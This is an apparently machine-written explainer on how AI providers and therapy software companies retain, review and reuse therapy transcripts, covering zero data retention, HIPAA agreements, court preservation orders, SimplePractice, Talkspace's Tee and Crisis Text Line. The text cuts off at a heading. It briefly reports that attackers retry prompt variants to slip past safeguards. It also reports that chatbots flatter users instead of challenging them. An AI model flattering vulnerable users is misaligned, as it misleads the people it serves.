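Transcripts that a provider's classifiers flag may be kept longest. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for API text, but up to two years for text that its classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

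AI providers can also store data outside their misuse logs. OpenAI's Responses API, one way to send text to its models, stores answers for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI and Google also cache processed prompts for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests.

### Five separate promises

A research team that wants to know whether a transcript is safe with a provider needs to ask about five things:

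- Training: will the company use the text to build or improve its models?
- Retention: how long does it keep the text, and what extends that period?
- Human review: can employees read it?
- Onward sharing: does anyone else receive it, such as a cloud host or the company that made the model?
- Courts: can a judge make the company keep the text or hand it over?

No provider can promise to defy a court order, so the answer to the last question depends mostly on whether the company still has the text. The table covers the other four questions except the one about sharing, where the answers vary too much to fit in a cell. The dates show when the terms applied. "Flagged" text is text that automated checks have marked as possible misuse.

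| Service | Trains on the text? | Keeps it for | Can staff read it? | Zero data retention | Business associate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API (November 2026) | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days | Yes, to investigate misuse | With approval | Yes |
| Claude API (December 2026) | Not by default | Up to 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years | If flagged | With approval; special terms for the newest models | Yes |
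| Gemini API, paid (2026) | Not unless the customer shares data | 55 days | If flagged | With approval for each project | Google Cloud is the usual route |
| Gemini on Google Cloud (2026) | Only with permission | Flagged prompts up to 90 days | If flagged | Yes, after changing some settings | Yes |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure (2025) | Only with permission | Up to 30 days | If flagged | With approval | Yes |
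| Amazon Bedrock (2025) | No | Not stored by default | No | The default | Yes |

Google keeps all prompts sent through the Gemini developer API for 55 days. On Google Cloud, it normally logs only the prompts that its checks flag, and by default it doesn't log even those for customers with a master agreement. A university with such an agreement therefore gets better terms than a lab that signs up online by itself.

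The company that handles a transcript may not be the one that made the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Amazon handles the data when a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, so the customer must rely on Amazon's terms. Anthropic handles the data when the customer uses Microsoft's Foundry platform instead. A clinic on Foundry needs a business associate agreement with Anthropic and a HIPAA setting on its Azure subscription.

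Published terms can also seem to conflict. For Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google writes that customers must enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems inspect the data there, but a lab whose ethics approval names every recipient should get written confirmation of whether Anthropic receives the data.

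Where transcripts are stored and processed also matters for European labs. OpenAI can store and process text in Europe, but only for customers it has approved for one of its retention controls. In the UK, it offers local storage but not local processing, so a British therapy client's words may still leave the country for processing.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after responding to a request. This is the strongest protection available for a transcript that must be sent outside the institution, but it has exceptions that are likely to affect large research projects.

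Scoring a corpus means sending thousands of similar requests, and providers offer batch services for this. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic keeps it for 29 days. Neither company's batch service qualifies for zero retention, nor do OpenAI's file uploads and fine-tuning jobs. Anthropic's standard business associate arrangement also doesn't cover its batch service.

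Under Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement, the API often accepts a request that uses an excluded feature, and the data is then kept for that feature's own retention period. For example, a student who switches a script to the batch service could put a whole corpus outside the arrangement without seeing an error. Organisations that have turned on Anthropic's HIPAA settings are better protected, because the API rejects requests that use most excluded features.

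Even under zero retention, Anthropic may also keep flagged text for up to two years, and it stores the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's exceptions include images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse material, which matters little for text. OpenAI keeps no misuse log for its transcription service, so by default it retains less from a session recording sent there than from a written transcript sent for scoring.

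Google must approve zero retention for each project on its developer API, and the lab must avoid features that store conversations. For Google Cloud, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how to turn off caching, which can otherwise keep derived data on disk for up to 24 hours.

### Stricter logging for the newest models

Zero retention became harder to get in 2026. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its Covered Models on every platform that offers them. *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic says some misuse only shows up across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards.

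Anthropic says its staff cannot read these logs by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, which creates a tamper-proof record each time. Some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI was testing a way to check for misuse across related requests without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's current terms include that system but also let the company withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

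Google Cloud keeps a log of every prompt and response for up to 30 days when a lab uses other companies' most capable models (Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families). A lab that already has zero retention with OpenAI must apply again to use those models through Google Cloud.

A team that got zero retention approved in 2025 should therefore check again before changing models. It may not need the newest model. Chen and colleagues compared six models with human raters and found an average agreement of 0.780 for the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.769 for Claude Opus 4.8. None of the six is on Anthropic's list of Covered Models.

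### Free accounts, discounts and feedback buttons

The terms for using the same model can differ greatly depending on how the researcher pays. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* treat API use as a paid service only if the project has an active billing account. Without one, Google can use prompts and answers to develop its products and machine learning, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. In the 2024 version, Google told users not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information to the unpaid service. That version also applied the paid data terms to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, even when they paid nothing.

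A paying lab can also end up under the unpaid terms. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier that takes up to 50% off the price of certain models in return for permission to use the data. That discount is attractive to a project that sends more than a million requests. But customers who share logged data with Google confirm that they have the permissions needed for Google to use it, and a researcher with licensed transcripts almost certainly doesn't have them.

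For Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026, Google stores requests and answers in the customer's own account for up to 55 days unless the owner turns this off or picks a shorter period. These logs are private to the project and separate from the misuse logs. Google doesn't train on them unless the customer shares them, but they are another copy of the transcript that a lab has to remember to delete.

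Personal chatbot accounts are usually the worst place for a transcript. Anthropic may train on chats from its consumer plans if the user allows it, and may use flagged chats to train its safety models even without that permission. Allowing training also extends retention from 30 days to five years.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company doesn't train on commercial customers' text by default, but may do so when someone gives feedback by reporting a bug or clicking the thumbs up or down button. The company keeps the associated data for five years. A research assistant who tests a prompt on a real session in a chat window and clicks "thumbs down" on a poor answer could make that session available for training.

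Transcripts can also leak through coding assistants. Organisations that join Anthropic's Development Partner Program share their sessions from Claude Code, its programming tool, with the company for up to two years, and the setting applies to every member of the organisation. If a student asks the tool to fix a script and it opens a transcript to see why the script failed, that text becomes part of the session.

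### When HIPAA requires a business associate agreement

When a clinic sends named transcripts to a commercial model for quality control, the company that runs the model becomes the clinic's business associate under HIPAA, so the two need a business associate agreement before the first upload. HHS wrote in its 2016 guidance on cloud computing that this applies even to a company that stores only encrypted records and doesn't have the key.

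A HIPAA business associate agreement limits what the provider may do with health information, requires it to protect that information and report breaches, and binds its subcontractors. It doesn't require immediate deletion. Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement, for example, allows the company to retain data protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs. A provider that retains no data still needs an agreement, because it receives the transcript.

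Signing a business associate agreement has become fairly easy. Eligible organisations can accept Anthropic's standard agreement online, and OpenAI offers a healthcare addendum. But both have gaps that a clinic could easily miss. Anthropic's agreement doesn't cover consumer plans, Claude Code, or its web console, where researchers often try out prompts. OpenAI's addendum doesn't cover live web search, so a clinic couldn't have a model look up a place that a client mentioned.

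Properly de-identified text needs no business associate agreement, because it is no longer protected health information. HHS's cloud guidance confirms that a company holding only de-identified data isn't a business associate. Chen and colleagues could send Alexander Street transcripts to three AI companies without signing an agreement because the transcripts were de-identified and the researchers weren't working on behalf of a clinic.

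A clinic that asks a commercial model to remove the names from its transcripts has to send the names first, so it needs an agreement that covers that request. At the 98% recall in the earlier example, most sessions would still contain an identifier after de-identification, and a clinic that uploads them without an agreement may be disclosing protected health information without permission. Signing an agreement even for de-identified transcripts would be a simple precaution.

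If clients authorised a clinic to release identifiable transcripts to a university lab that HIPAA doesn't cover, HIPAA doesn't require the lab to sign a business associate agreement with an AI company. The lab must still follow the consent form and the ethics board's conditions. If the lab holds a limited data set, the AI company would have to accept the restrictions in the lab's data use agreement, including a promise not to identify anyone, which standard API terms are unlikely to contain.

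### What happened to OpenAI's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The Times wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. OpenAI had told users that it deleted such data within 30 days, and the order applied even to chats that users had deleted.

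OpenAI said at the time that the order covered personal ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT's enterprise and education editions or API customers with zero retention. The court ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. If a lab scored transcripts through the ordinary API in June 2025, OpenAI would not have deleted them in July as the lab expected.

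In November 2025 Judge Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. Wang considered de-identification and a court order restricting access sufficient protection, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts, so it didn't include research transcripts sent through the API.

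OpenAI didn't break its API terms by complying with the preservation order, because those terms allow longer retention when the law requires it. Anthropic's terms have a similar exception. The customers unaffected by the order were mostly those for whom OpenAI had no logs, which is the best practical argument for zero retention.

US federal courts protect confidential conversations between therapists and patients from disclosure, under a privilege that the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It isn't settled whether the privilege would protect a copy in an AI company's misuse log. Someone would first have to know the copy existed and object to its disclosure, but a client whose therapist or researcher uploaded the session probably wouldn't know about it.

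### Checking and enforcing the terms

Researchers can check a provider's data-retention settings more easily than they can check whether the provider follows them. Google Cloud has a command that reports whether caching is on, and it shows a banner when zero retention is active for an OpenAI model. Researchers can't use either one to look inside Google's systems and confirm that the logs are empty.

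Independent auditors examine large providers' security controls, and a university can ask for their reports before it signs a contract. An audit can show that a company has a deletion process and followed it in the cases the auditor sampled, but it can't prove that any particular transcript was deleted. Anthropic offers eligible organisations access logs and lets them encrypt retained data with their own keys. Customers can't use their own keys to encrypt Google's misuse logs.

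If a provider breaks its terms, the customer, usually a university or clinic, can sue for breach of contract but may struggle to show a financial loss. The client whose session leaked isn't a party to the contract. Under a business associate agreement, HHS can also penalise the provider directly for certain violations.

Consumer protection law applies even without a health care contract. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and in January 2024 its staff warned AI companies that breaking a promise not to train on customers' data could be illegal. The commission can also make a company delete its models, as it did in 2021 with models the photo app Everalbum had built from users' photos. But it has to learn of a violation before it can act, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular transcript was used to train a model.

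Researchers can at least record which model and terms they relied on. Terms changed several times in 2026, so an ethics statement should give the model, platform, account type, dates of use and applicable retention period. The team should also save a copy of the terms.

### Chen and colleagues' API claim

According to the ethics statement, "the generative AI API" the team used doesn't train on submitted data, but the study used APIs from three companies. The singular "API" is probably left over from the original submission, which used GPT-4o-mini for every measure. The team moved the emotion ratings to Gemini during revision.

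The claim is accurate for OpenAI, which since 1 March 2023 has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. The team used GPT-4o-mini in January 2025 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026, both after that change. Anthropic has the same default and received only the samples for the comparison.

For Google, the claim holds if the team used a project with billing and didn't agree to data sharing. That seems very likely, since rating 122,939 client turns three times each takes about 369,000 requests, far more than a free allowance would be expected to cover. Gemini 3.5 Flash also isn't on Google's current list of discounted models that require data sharing. But the paper gives only model versions and access dates, so readers can't confirm either condition.

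The claim also covers only training. Unless the team had special terms, all three companies could have kept the text for some time. OpenAI would normally have deleted the January 2025 requests by early March, about two months before the preservation order. OpenAI and Anthropic would have kept the June 2026 requests until July, and Google would have kept them until August if the team used the developer API. Text that Anthropic's classifiers flagged could remain until mid-2028.

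None of this makes the study reckless, since the transcripts were already available through libraries and each request contained a fragment with no name attached. The statement would have been more informative if it had covered each company's policies on data retention and human review.

### Running a model locally

A team can avoid provider terms by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, and running it on a computer the team controls. This also avoids the question of whether a licence lets the AI company receive the text. Sending transcripts to a company that hosts an open-weight model raises both issues again, because that company is also a provider.

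Small models can run offline on modest hardware. Adeseye and colleagues ran models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on a machine with an eight-core processor and 32 GB of memory. Their better model correctly classified more than 95% of weak indirect identifiers, such as a general location. A human reviewer did better on direct identifiers, correctly classifying at least 98.5%.

Rating a therapist's skill is harder. Pillai and colleagues tested three open-weight models on the 60-item checklist that their expert supervisors used. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on items the therapist met and items the therapist missed, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, scored highest at 0.72. A larger Gemma model, with 26 billion parameters, scored 0.67.

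The prompt mattered about as much as the model. Qwen scored 0.72 when it found evidence in the transcript before judging each item, 0.67 when it judged first and explained afterwards, and 0.65 when a second model criticised its answers. The best set-up also distinguished cognitive behavioural therapy from ordinary supportive sessions in a separate trial. That is good enough for comparing groups of sessions, but I wouldn't trust it to assess one therapist.

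These scores don't show how much accuracy a team loses by staying local, because Pillai and colleagues tested no commercial models, Chen and colleagues tested no open-weight ones, and the two studies used different tasks and measures. Chen and colleagues' comparison gives some reason for optimism, since all six models averaged above 0.70 despite a roughly tenfold range in cost. Emotion was the exception, with average agreement ranging from 0.606 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.743 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A weak local model could also score low on emotion.

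The loss of speed from running a model locally is easier to predict. At one request a second, a single machine would take about 17 days to process the roughly 1.5 million requests in Chen and colleagues' study. But a local model stays the same for as long as the team keeps the file, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model behind an API. Chen and colleagues list such changes among their study's limitations.

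A team can test a local model's accuracy on its own data before it uploads anything. Chen and colleagues checked most of their measures on 50 to 450 hand-rated turns and published their prompts. A lab could run the same kind of test on a local model and keep the transcripts in-house for every measure where the model agrees well enough with human raters. If only the emotion ratings fell short, the lab could send a provider just the turns needed for those, preferably under zero retention.

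## Therapy companies that reuse patients' transcripts

Running a model locally keeps transcripts away from AI companies, but many sessions are already on a software company's servers. Note-taking services and online therapy platforms need session transcripts, and some keep them afterwards to improve their products. A client's transcripts can end up in a development dataset because of the software their therapist uses to write notes, even if the client has never heard of a research study.

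### How a service contract permits reuse

A therapist who uses such software signs a business associate agreement with the company. Under *45 CFR § 164.502* (2019), the company may use protected health information only as that agreement allows or as the law requires. Improving its own products isn't normally part of the service, so the company needs another legal basis to use transcripts for that.

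De-identification can allow a company that handles therapy transcripts for providers to reuse them. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* covers health information organisations, which handle records on behalf of health care providers, but the same reasoning applies to any business associate, including one that transcribes therapy. Removing the identifiers is itself a use of protected health information, so the company can do it only if its business associate agreement authorises it. Once the text meets the HIPAA de-identification standard, the company can use it for any purpose that other laws permit.

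Whether a company may de-identify sessions for its own benefit therefore depends on a clause in its business associate agreement, which the client never sees. Without that clause, the company violates HIPAA however well it removes the names. If the clause is there, HIPAA requires nothing further from the therapist or the client. HIPAA even lets a clinic send records out for de-identification when it doesn't plan to use the result.

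The arrangement assumes that the health care provider can bargain with the company, but a therapist working alone usually can't. SimplePractice, which sells practice management software, has therapists accept its agreement by ticking a box when they open a trial account, and they don't sign again when they start paying. Most Talkspace clients see independently contracted therapists, according to Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025), and for those clients the platform is the therapist's business associate. Formally, the therapist decides what the platform may do with the sessions, but the therapist also depends on it for clients.

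### Limits on sale, re-identification and broken promises

HIPAA bans the sale of protected health information without the client's authorisation. Sale means disclosing the information in return for direct or indirect payment from whoever receives it. Exceptions allow a clinic to charge a researcher a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data, and allow a provider to acquire another provider's records when it buys that provider. The second exception matters for companies like Talkspace, which the hospital operator Universal Health Services agreed in March 2026 to buy for $835 million.

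The ban doesn't cover de-identified transcripts or the sale of a product that a company has built or improved with them. A company can therefore truthfully say "we never sell your data" while making a lot of money from that data.

California regulates some patient data that HIPAA doesn't. A 2020 act, AB 713, added California Civil Code's *Section 1798.148* (2023), which covers patient data de-identified to the HIPAA standard. Since January 2021, the section has set terms for any contract to sell or license such data if either party lives or does business in California. The contract must state that the data includes de-identified patient information, prohibit re-identification, and forbid passing the data to anyone who hasn't accepted equally strict terms. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *The California Consumer Privacy Act Regulates De-identified Patient Information*, these rules bind even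 parties that the state's general privacy act doesn't otherwise cover. Companies that disclose such data must also tell the public which HIPAA de-identification method they used, as Inside Privacy's *California Legislature Adopts CCPA Exemption for Information Deidentified* explains.

The section also prohibits any "business or other person" from re-identifying the data, with exceptions that include treatment, public health and research under the Common Rule. This prohibition is much closer to the British offence than to HIPAA. A data broker who used a search agent to find the clients' names from a de-identified corpus would violate it. A man who recognised his ex-wife while reading the corpus probably wouldn't, because the section defines re-identification as reversing the de-identification.

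The contract terms apply only when a company sells or licenses data, so they do not cover a company that keeps transcripts in-house to improve its own software.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already acted against companies that misled people about health data. Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, lists its orders against the online therapy company BetterHelp, the online mental health provider Cerebral and the prescription discount service GoodRx. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of giving clients' email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook and other advertisers, despite promising to keep them private. The Health Breach Notification Rule, which the FTC used against GoodRx, requires health apps not covered by HIPAA to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. An expanded version of the rule took effect in July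 2024.

All three cases concerned advertising, and none involved transcripts used to develop AI. A company that discloses this use in its privacy policy has made no promise against it for the FTC to enforce. The FTC is better placed to act when a company changes its policy after collecting the data. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on data collected under the old one could be unfair or deceptive.

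### SimplePractice's default setting

SimplePractice's Note Taker records a session, transcribes it and drafts a progress note. The company deletes the audio as soon as it has the text. Until June 2026 it also deleted the transcript when the therapist signed the note, or after seven days. According to SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs*, the company now keeps a de-identified copy instead when retention is on. Retention stayed off for therapists who already used Note Taker unless they turned it on. For anyone who enabled Note Taker from mid-June (the company gives both 16 and 17 June), retention is on until they turn it off.

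SimplePractice says it doesn't use the copies to train a model. Its staff compare transcripts with the notes the software produced, then rewrite the model's prompts. Anthropic supplies the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon may use the text for its own purposes. SimplePractice also says it will never sell transcripts and isn't building an AI therapist.

This use is narrower than the one critics described a year earlier. Upheal, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, wrote that SimplePractice's privacy policy allowed it to train AI on de-identified transcripts, and that SimplePractice announced on 11 June 2025 that it would start work on an opt-out. Transcripts that are used only to improve prompts can't be extracted from a model's weights. But improving prompts still requires people to see sessions, because someone has to read a transcript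 to judge whether the note was any good.

There is a decent case for reusing transcripts, because AI notes can be badly wrong and the errors go into medical records. ClearHealthCosts reports that notes from another company, Alma, introduced suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse that nobody had mentioned in the session. Alma said it was working on the problem. Finding such errors requires comparing the notes with what people said. SimplePractice also did not change existing customers' settings, offers an opt-out for a therapist, a client or a single session, and lets those who opt out keep every feature.

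#### Removing and unlinking

SimplePractice (2026) runs each transcript through three machine-learning tools to meet the Safe Harbor standard. Using several tools is sensible, since in Burkin's tests on nursing notes a second detector caught most of what the first one missed. The company also screens out "unique stories", which Safe Harbor doesn't explicitly require. This screening might have caught the choir director's accident in the earlier example. The company doesn't explain how the screening works or give a miss rate for any of the tools.

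Even a low miss rate matters at this scale. Suppose 10,000 of the company's 250,000 therapists left retention on and recorded 20 sessions a week each. At 99.9% recall, which left an identifier in 6% of sessions in the earlier example, roughly 12,000 sessions a week would still contain one. Few people would see them, because the company limits access to a small number of trained employees and logs what they open, but that is weak support for the claim in its FAQs that nobody can re-identify the transcripts. The company itself acknowledges, in its article on de-identification, that life events in free text might identify someone.

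The FAQs illustrate the process with a sample transcript in which a Jane Doe reports anxiety after moving house. It contains a name, a full address, a phone number and an email address, all of which software can easily find. It reads like a therapist's summary rather than a client talking, and it mentions no nicknames or siblings.

The more useful protection is what the company calls de-coupling, which means storing each transcript with no link to the client, therapist, practice or appointment date. This also seems to separate a client's sessions from one another. If so, a reader can't easily combine details from different weeks, as they could in a published corpus that links all of a client's sessions.

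De-coupling means that SimplePractice can't find a client's transcript to delete it on request. For the same reason, the company says it would have nothing to hand over if a court demanded one. A client can't have both deletion on request and this protection from courts. I think most would prefer the protection, provided that someone had asked them before the transcript went into the pool.

#### The therapists' objections

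The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for therapists, warned its members about re-identification, informed consent and future uses of the data. ClearHealthCosts adds that most people never read terms they accept with one click, so they get the default setting. Therapists also told the site they feared that recordings of their work would be used to train their replacements.

SimplePractice explicitly denies that last point, but its denial covers only current policy. The retained text falls outside HIPAA, and nobody can withdraw a session from it. If the company changed its plans in 2030, it would still have the sessions from 2026, and the main obstacle to using them would be possible FTC action over a broken promise.

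ClearHealthCosts also asked whether the practice meets HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, which limits a use of health information to what its purpose requires. The company's spokesperson replied that it doesn't use protected health information to improve Note Taker, because it de-identifies the transcripts first. But HHS treats de-identification itself as a use of that information. The practice would probably still meet the rule, because the company can't remove the names from a transcript without processing all of it.

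The arrangement is weakest in protecting clients. SimplePractice gives therapists a client guide and a sample consent form, and tells them to ask their licensing board or a lawyer whether they need to change their own forms. Therapists can ask each client and adjust that client's setting to match the answer, but a transcript goes into the pool even if nobody asked the client. A group practice can't enforce its own policy because only the individual clinician can change the setting, even though the practice is usually the covered entity accountable to HHS.

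### What other vendors promise

Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, says in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) that contracts between health systems and AI vendors vary on whether the vendor may train on recordings or transcripts. A therapist comparing products has to read each contract, and so would a client who wanted to know where the record of a session went.

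| Company | What happens to session data after it is processed | Use in AI development | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePractice (Note Taker) | Keeps a de-identified transcript unless the therapist opted out | Improves prompts; no model training | The therapist |
| Talkspace (therapy) | Keeps messages in the client's record | Any purpose once de-identified, including AI tools | The client, by not using the service |
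| Sessions Health | Removes identifiers, then may pass the rest to contractors | Contractors may use it only to provide the service | The therapist, by leaving AI features off |
| Vendor on Michigan Public | Stores transcripts on US servers, deletes audio | None | Not needed for training |

The third row comes from Sessions Health's *Addendum for Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Service(s)*, under which enabling the features counts as agreeing to the terms. In the last row, a company representative told Michigan Public (2026) that session content "is not repurposed for training". So a company can evidently sell note-taking without reusing sessions, though that doesn't show its notes are as accurate as a rival's. Eleos also reuses sessions, but with both clients' and therapists' consent.

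### Talkspace and Tee

Talkspace has much more text than a note-taking service because many of its clients type to their therapists. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* quotes Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, telling investors that the company had 140 million messages containing 8 billion words. That is about as many words as in 1.4 million of the Eleos recordings.

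In August 2025, Talkspace told investors that it was building language models from its de-identified clinical data (Fierce Healthcare, *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*). It was also considering licensing the models to other organisations (Behavioral Health Business, *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*, 2025). The first public product from this work, an AI companion called Tee, came out in June 2026 at $19.99 a month. Tee is a general language model that Talkspace trained further on its own data, and the company says it isn't a therapist.

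Cohen argues for Tee on safety grounds. He told the investment bank TD Cowen (2026) that millions of people already discuss their mental health with chatbots that were never trained for it and that flatter people instead of challenging them. Tee uses algorithms to screen for signs of suicide risk, violence and abuse, and clinicians monitor what is flagged. Talkspace developed these algorithms for its therapy service and has used the one for suicide risk since 2019 to alert therapists about their own clients. These alerts are probably the best example of reuse that benefits the people whose sessions are involved.

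#### What the clients agreed to

In a mid-2026 profile, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's business magazine wrote that Talkspace built its model on anonymised interactions "that users had consented to share". The phrase is the magazine's, not a quotation from Cohen, and it's hard to reconcile with the company's documents.

Talkspace's March 2025 notice of privacy practices allows the company to use or disclose de-identified information "for any purpose, without your further authorization or consent", and lists AI tools as one example. A HIPAA notice is meant to inform clients, so it takes effect without their agreement. Talkspace's July *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists chat transcripts, audio and video among the data the company can use to develop new products, and advises people uncomfortable with its practices not to use the service. Clients do accept this policy when they sign up. If that is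 the consent the magazine meant, it is the same sort of platform agreement that covered the earlier study of health care workers' messages, except that the study had an ethics board.

The timing makes it more doubtful. Talkspace launched in 2012 and says its data covers twelve years of therapy. The notice applies later changes to all the information the company already has, so the 2025 terms apply even to someone who stopped therapy in 2016. In 2022, three US senators asked about the company's data practices, and its chief legal officer replied that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Talkspace could argue that de-identified text is no longer treatment data, or that an AI companion has a therapeutic purpose, but I doubt many clients would have read the sentence that way.

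Some Talkspace clients have better terms because someone negotiated for them. The company provides free therapy to teenagers in New York City, and after parent advocates complained about website trackers in 2024, it agreed to change its data collection policy there. A city spokesperson told Proof News that Talkspace may use the data only to provide the service. The notice allows such deals with the words "except as otherwise agreed to", but individual clients have nobody to negotiate for them. The privacy policy lets anyone ask the company to delete their data, but deletion probably wouldn't cover text it has already de-identified or a model it has already trained.

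People who use Tee get more say over their data than the therapy clients whose data went into it. Under Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in November, the company must separately ask for a user's explicit permission before it sends personal information to outside AI providers such as OpenAI and Google. Those providers can't train on it or keep it, except where the law requires them to.

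Talkspace also advertises "HIPAA-grade" privacy for Tee. HIPAA has no such category, and a company can match its security rules without being subject to its other rules. Whether HIPAA protects a particular Tee chat depends on whether Talkspace was acting as a health care provider, or for one, at the time. If it wasn't, the user's main protections are the privacy policy and the FTC.

### A client's messages in court

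In 2021, the health system AdventHealth dismissed a nurse practitioner who was nearly nine months pregnant. She used Talkspace, an employee benefit, to discuss her worries about money and finding another job. She then sued for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers obtained a court order for her Talkspace records, which included everything she had typed to the therapist. Proof News reports that the therapist was shocked at how much there was. The judge ruled for AdventHealth.

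On the published facts, nobody in this case breached HIPAA. The privacy rule allows disclosure under a court order, and Talkspace's notice tells clients so. The privilege that protects therapy conversations in federal court is often lost when a patient makes their own emotional state part of the case. Calling the therapist as a witness wouldn't have helped. The messages came from her own record, so reuse for AI played no part.

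The nurse's lawyer, Peter Andreone, told Proof News that normal therapy would have left no written evidence of everything discussed. Keeping full transcripts therefore affects patients' privacy even if the company never trains a model on them. Alvarez points out in The Markup that a record of someone's lowest moments can also count against them in custody disputes, immigration cases and applications for security clearance.

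SimplePractice's design protects transcripts from legal requests better than Talkspace's, because the identifiable transcript exists for at most a week and a lawyer would have to ask for it within that time. A messaging service can't easily copy this, because its clients and therapists want to scroll back through the conversation. It could offer clients automatic deletion after a few months, though medical record-keeping rules might limit that. Tee's policy rules out giving employers anyone's transcripts, but Talkspace can still answer a valid subpoena, so an employer could in principle get transcripts that way, as AdventHealth did.

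### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The best-known dispute of this kind, which ended in 2022, involved Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, some of them suicidal. In 2018 the charity helped set up Loris, a company that sold software to make customer service conversations more empathetic. The charity gave Loris anonymised data from its conversations and owned part of the company.

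Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. The charity replied that it removed personal details before sharing data, and that people accepted terms disclosing the sharing when they first texted. Within days it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Omlumi's *Is your therapy app actually private* cites the case as evidence that even crisis services' data can be reused commercially.

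The charity's defence resembled the ones companies offer now, and it may have been legally sound. The charity was probably outside HIPAA anyway, because its service was free and it didn't bill insurers. The defence failed because people were appalled that a suicidal teenager's texts might help a business handle complaints, and because someone in a crisis can't meaningfully agree to terms of service. The Dutch service 113 relies on similar terms, but its researchers used the conversations to study suicide prevention.

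People seem to care about what their data is used for at least as much as whether it is anonymous. Using transcripts to improve progress notes is fairly close to what clients came for, and closer than using them to build an AI companion that the company sells to other people.

### When clients sell their own sessions

Clients can also supply sessions themselves. A website that paid clients for recordings of their therapy sessions would need no business associate agreement or authorisation form, because HIPAA doesn't restrict what patients do with their own information. The website would get consent directly from clients, whom the companies above rarely ask.

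The consent would also be flawed in other ways. A client short of money is under pressure to say yes, and if the buyer is anonymous, the client can't find out who has the recording or get it back. The therapist's voice is on it too, and some states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to being recorded. The relatives and friends the client talks about get no more protection than they do elsewhere. California's rules on de-identified patient data probably wouldn't apply either, since the recording wouldn't have been de-identified.

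### Would asking clients cost much?

Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Berkeley, contrasts therapists' training in informed consent with what happens on a platform: "They just click it." The companies have followed HIPAA's logic, in which consent matters only while records are identifiable. For therapy transcripts, that logic depends on removing the identifiers successfully, and the companies haven't published the figures needed to check whether they have.

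Asking clients for permission has drawbacks. Some would refuse, and if they differed from the rest, for instance because they had more to hide or had worse experiences with institutions, the software might serve them less well. Therapists also have limited time at the start of treatment, and a new client may find a question about data retention alarming.

I don't find this very persuasive for note-taking software. The therapist should already be getting permission to record, and asking separately about keeping the text would take another minute. SimplePractice already has the setting for each client, so it could leave retention off until the therapist confirms that the client agreed. It would get fewer transcripts, but improving a prompt takes far fewer than training a model.

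Talkspace would have a harder time getting consent, because it would have to write to people who left years ago, and many wouldn't answer. It could still have asked current clients before it built Tee and used only the messages of those who said yes. With 140 million messages, even a fairly low rate of agreement would have left it with a very large dataset.

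## Models and synthetic transcripts made from real sessions

Talkspace used therapy messages to train its AI companion, Tee. People who chat with Tee don't see those messages, but whether clients' words could still appear in a chat depends on memorisation, a model's capacity to reproduce or reveal particular items of its training data. During training, a model gets better at predicting the next word in its examples. Most of what it learns is general, such as how counsellors tend to respond to grief. But storing a sentence also helps it predict the next word in that sentence, so models end up storing some of their training text almost word for word.

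### Extraction and membership inference

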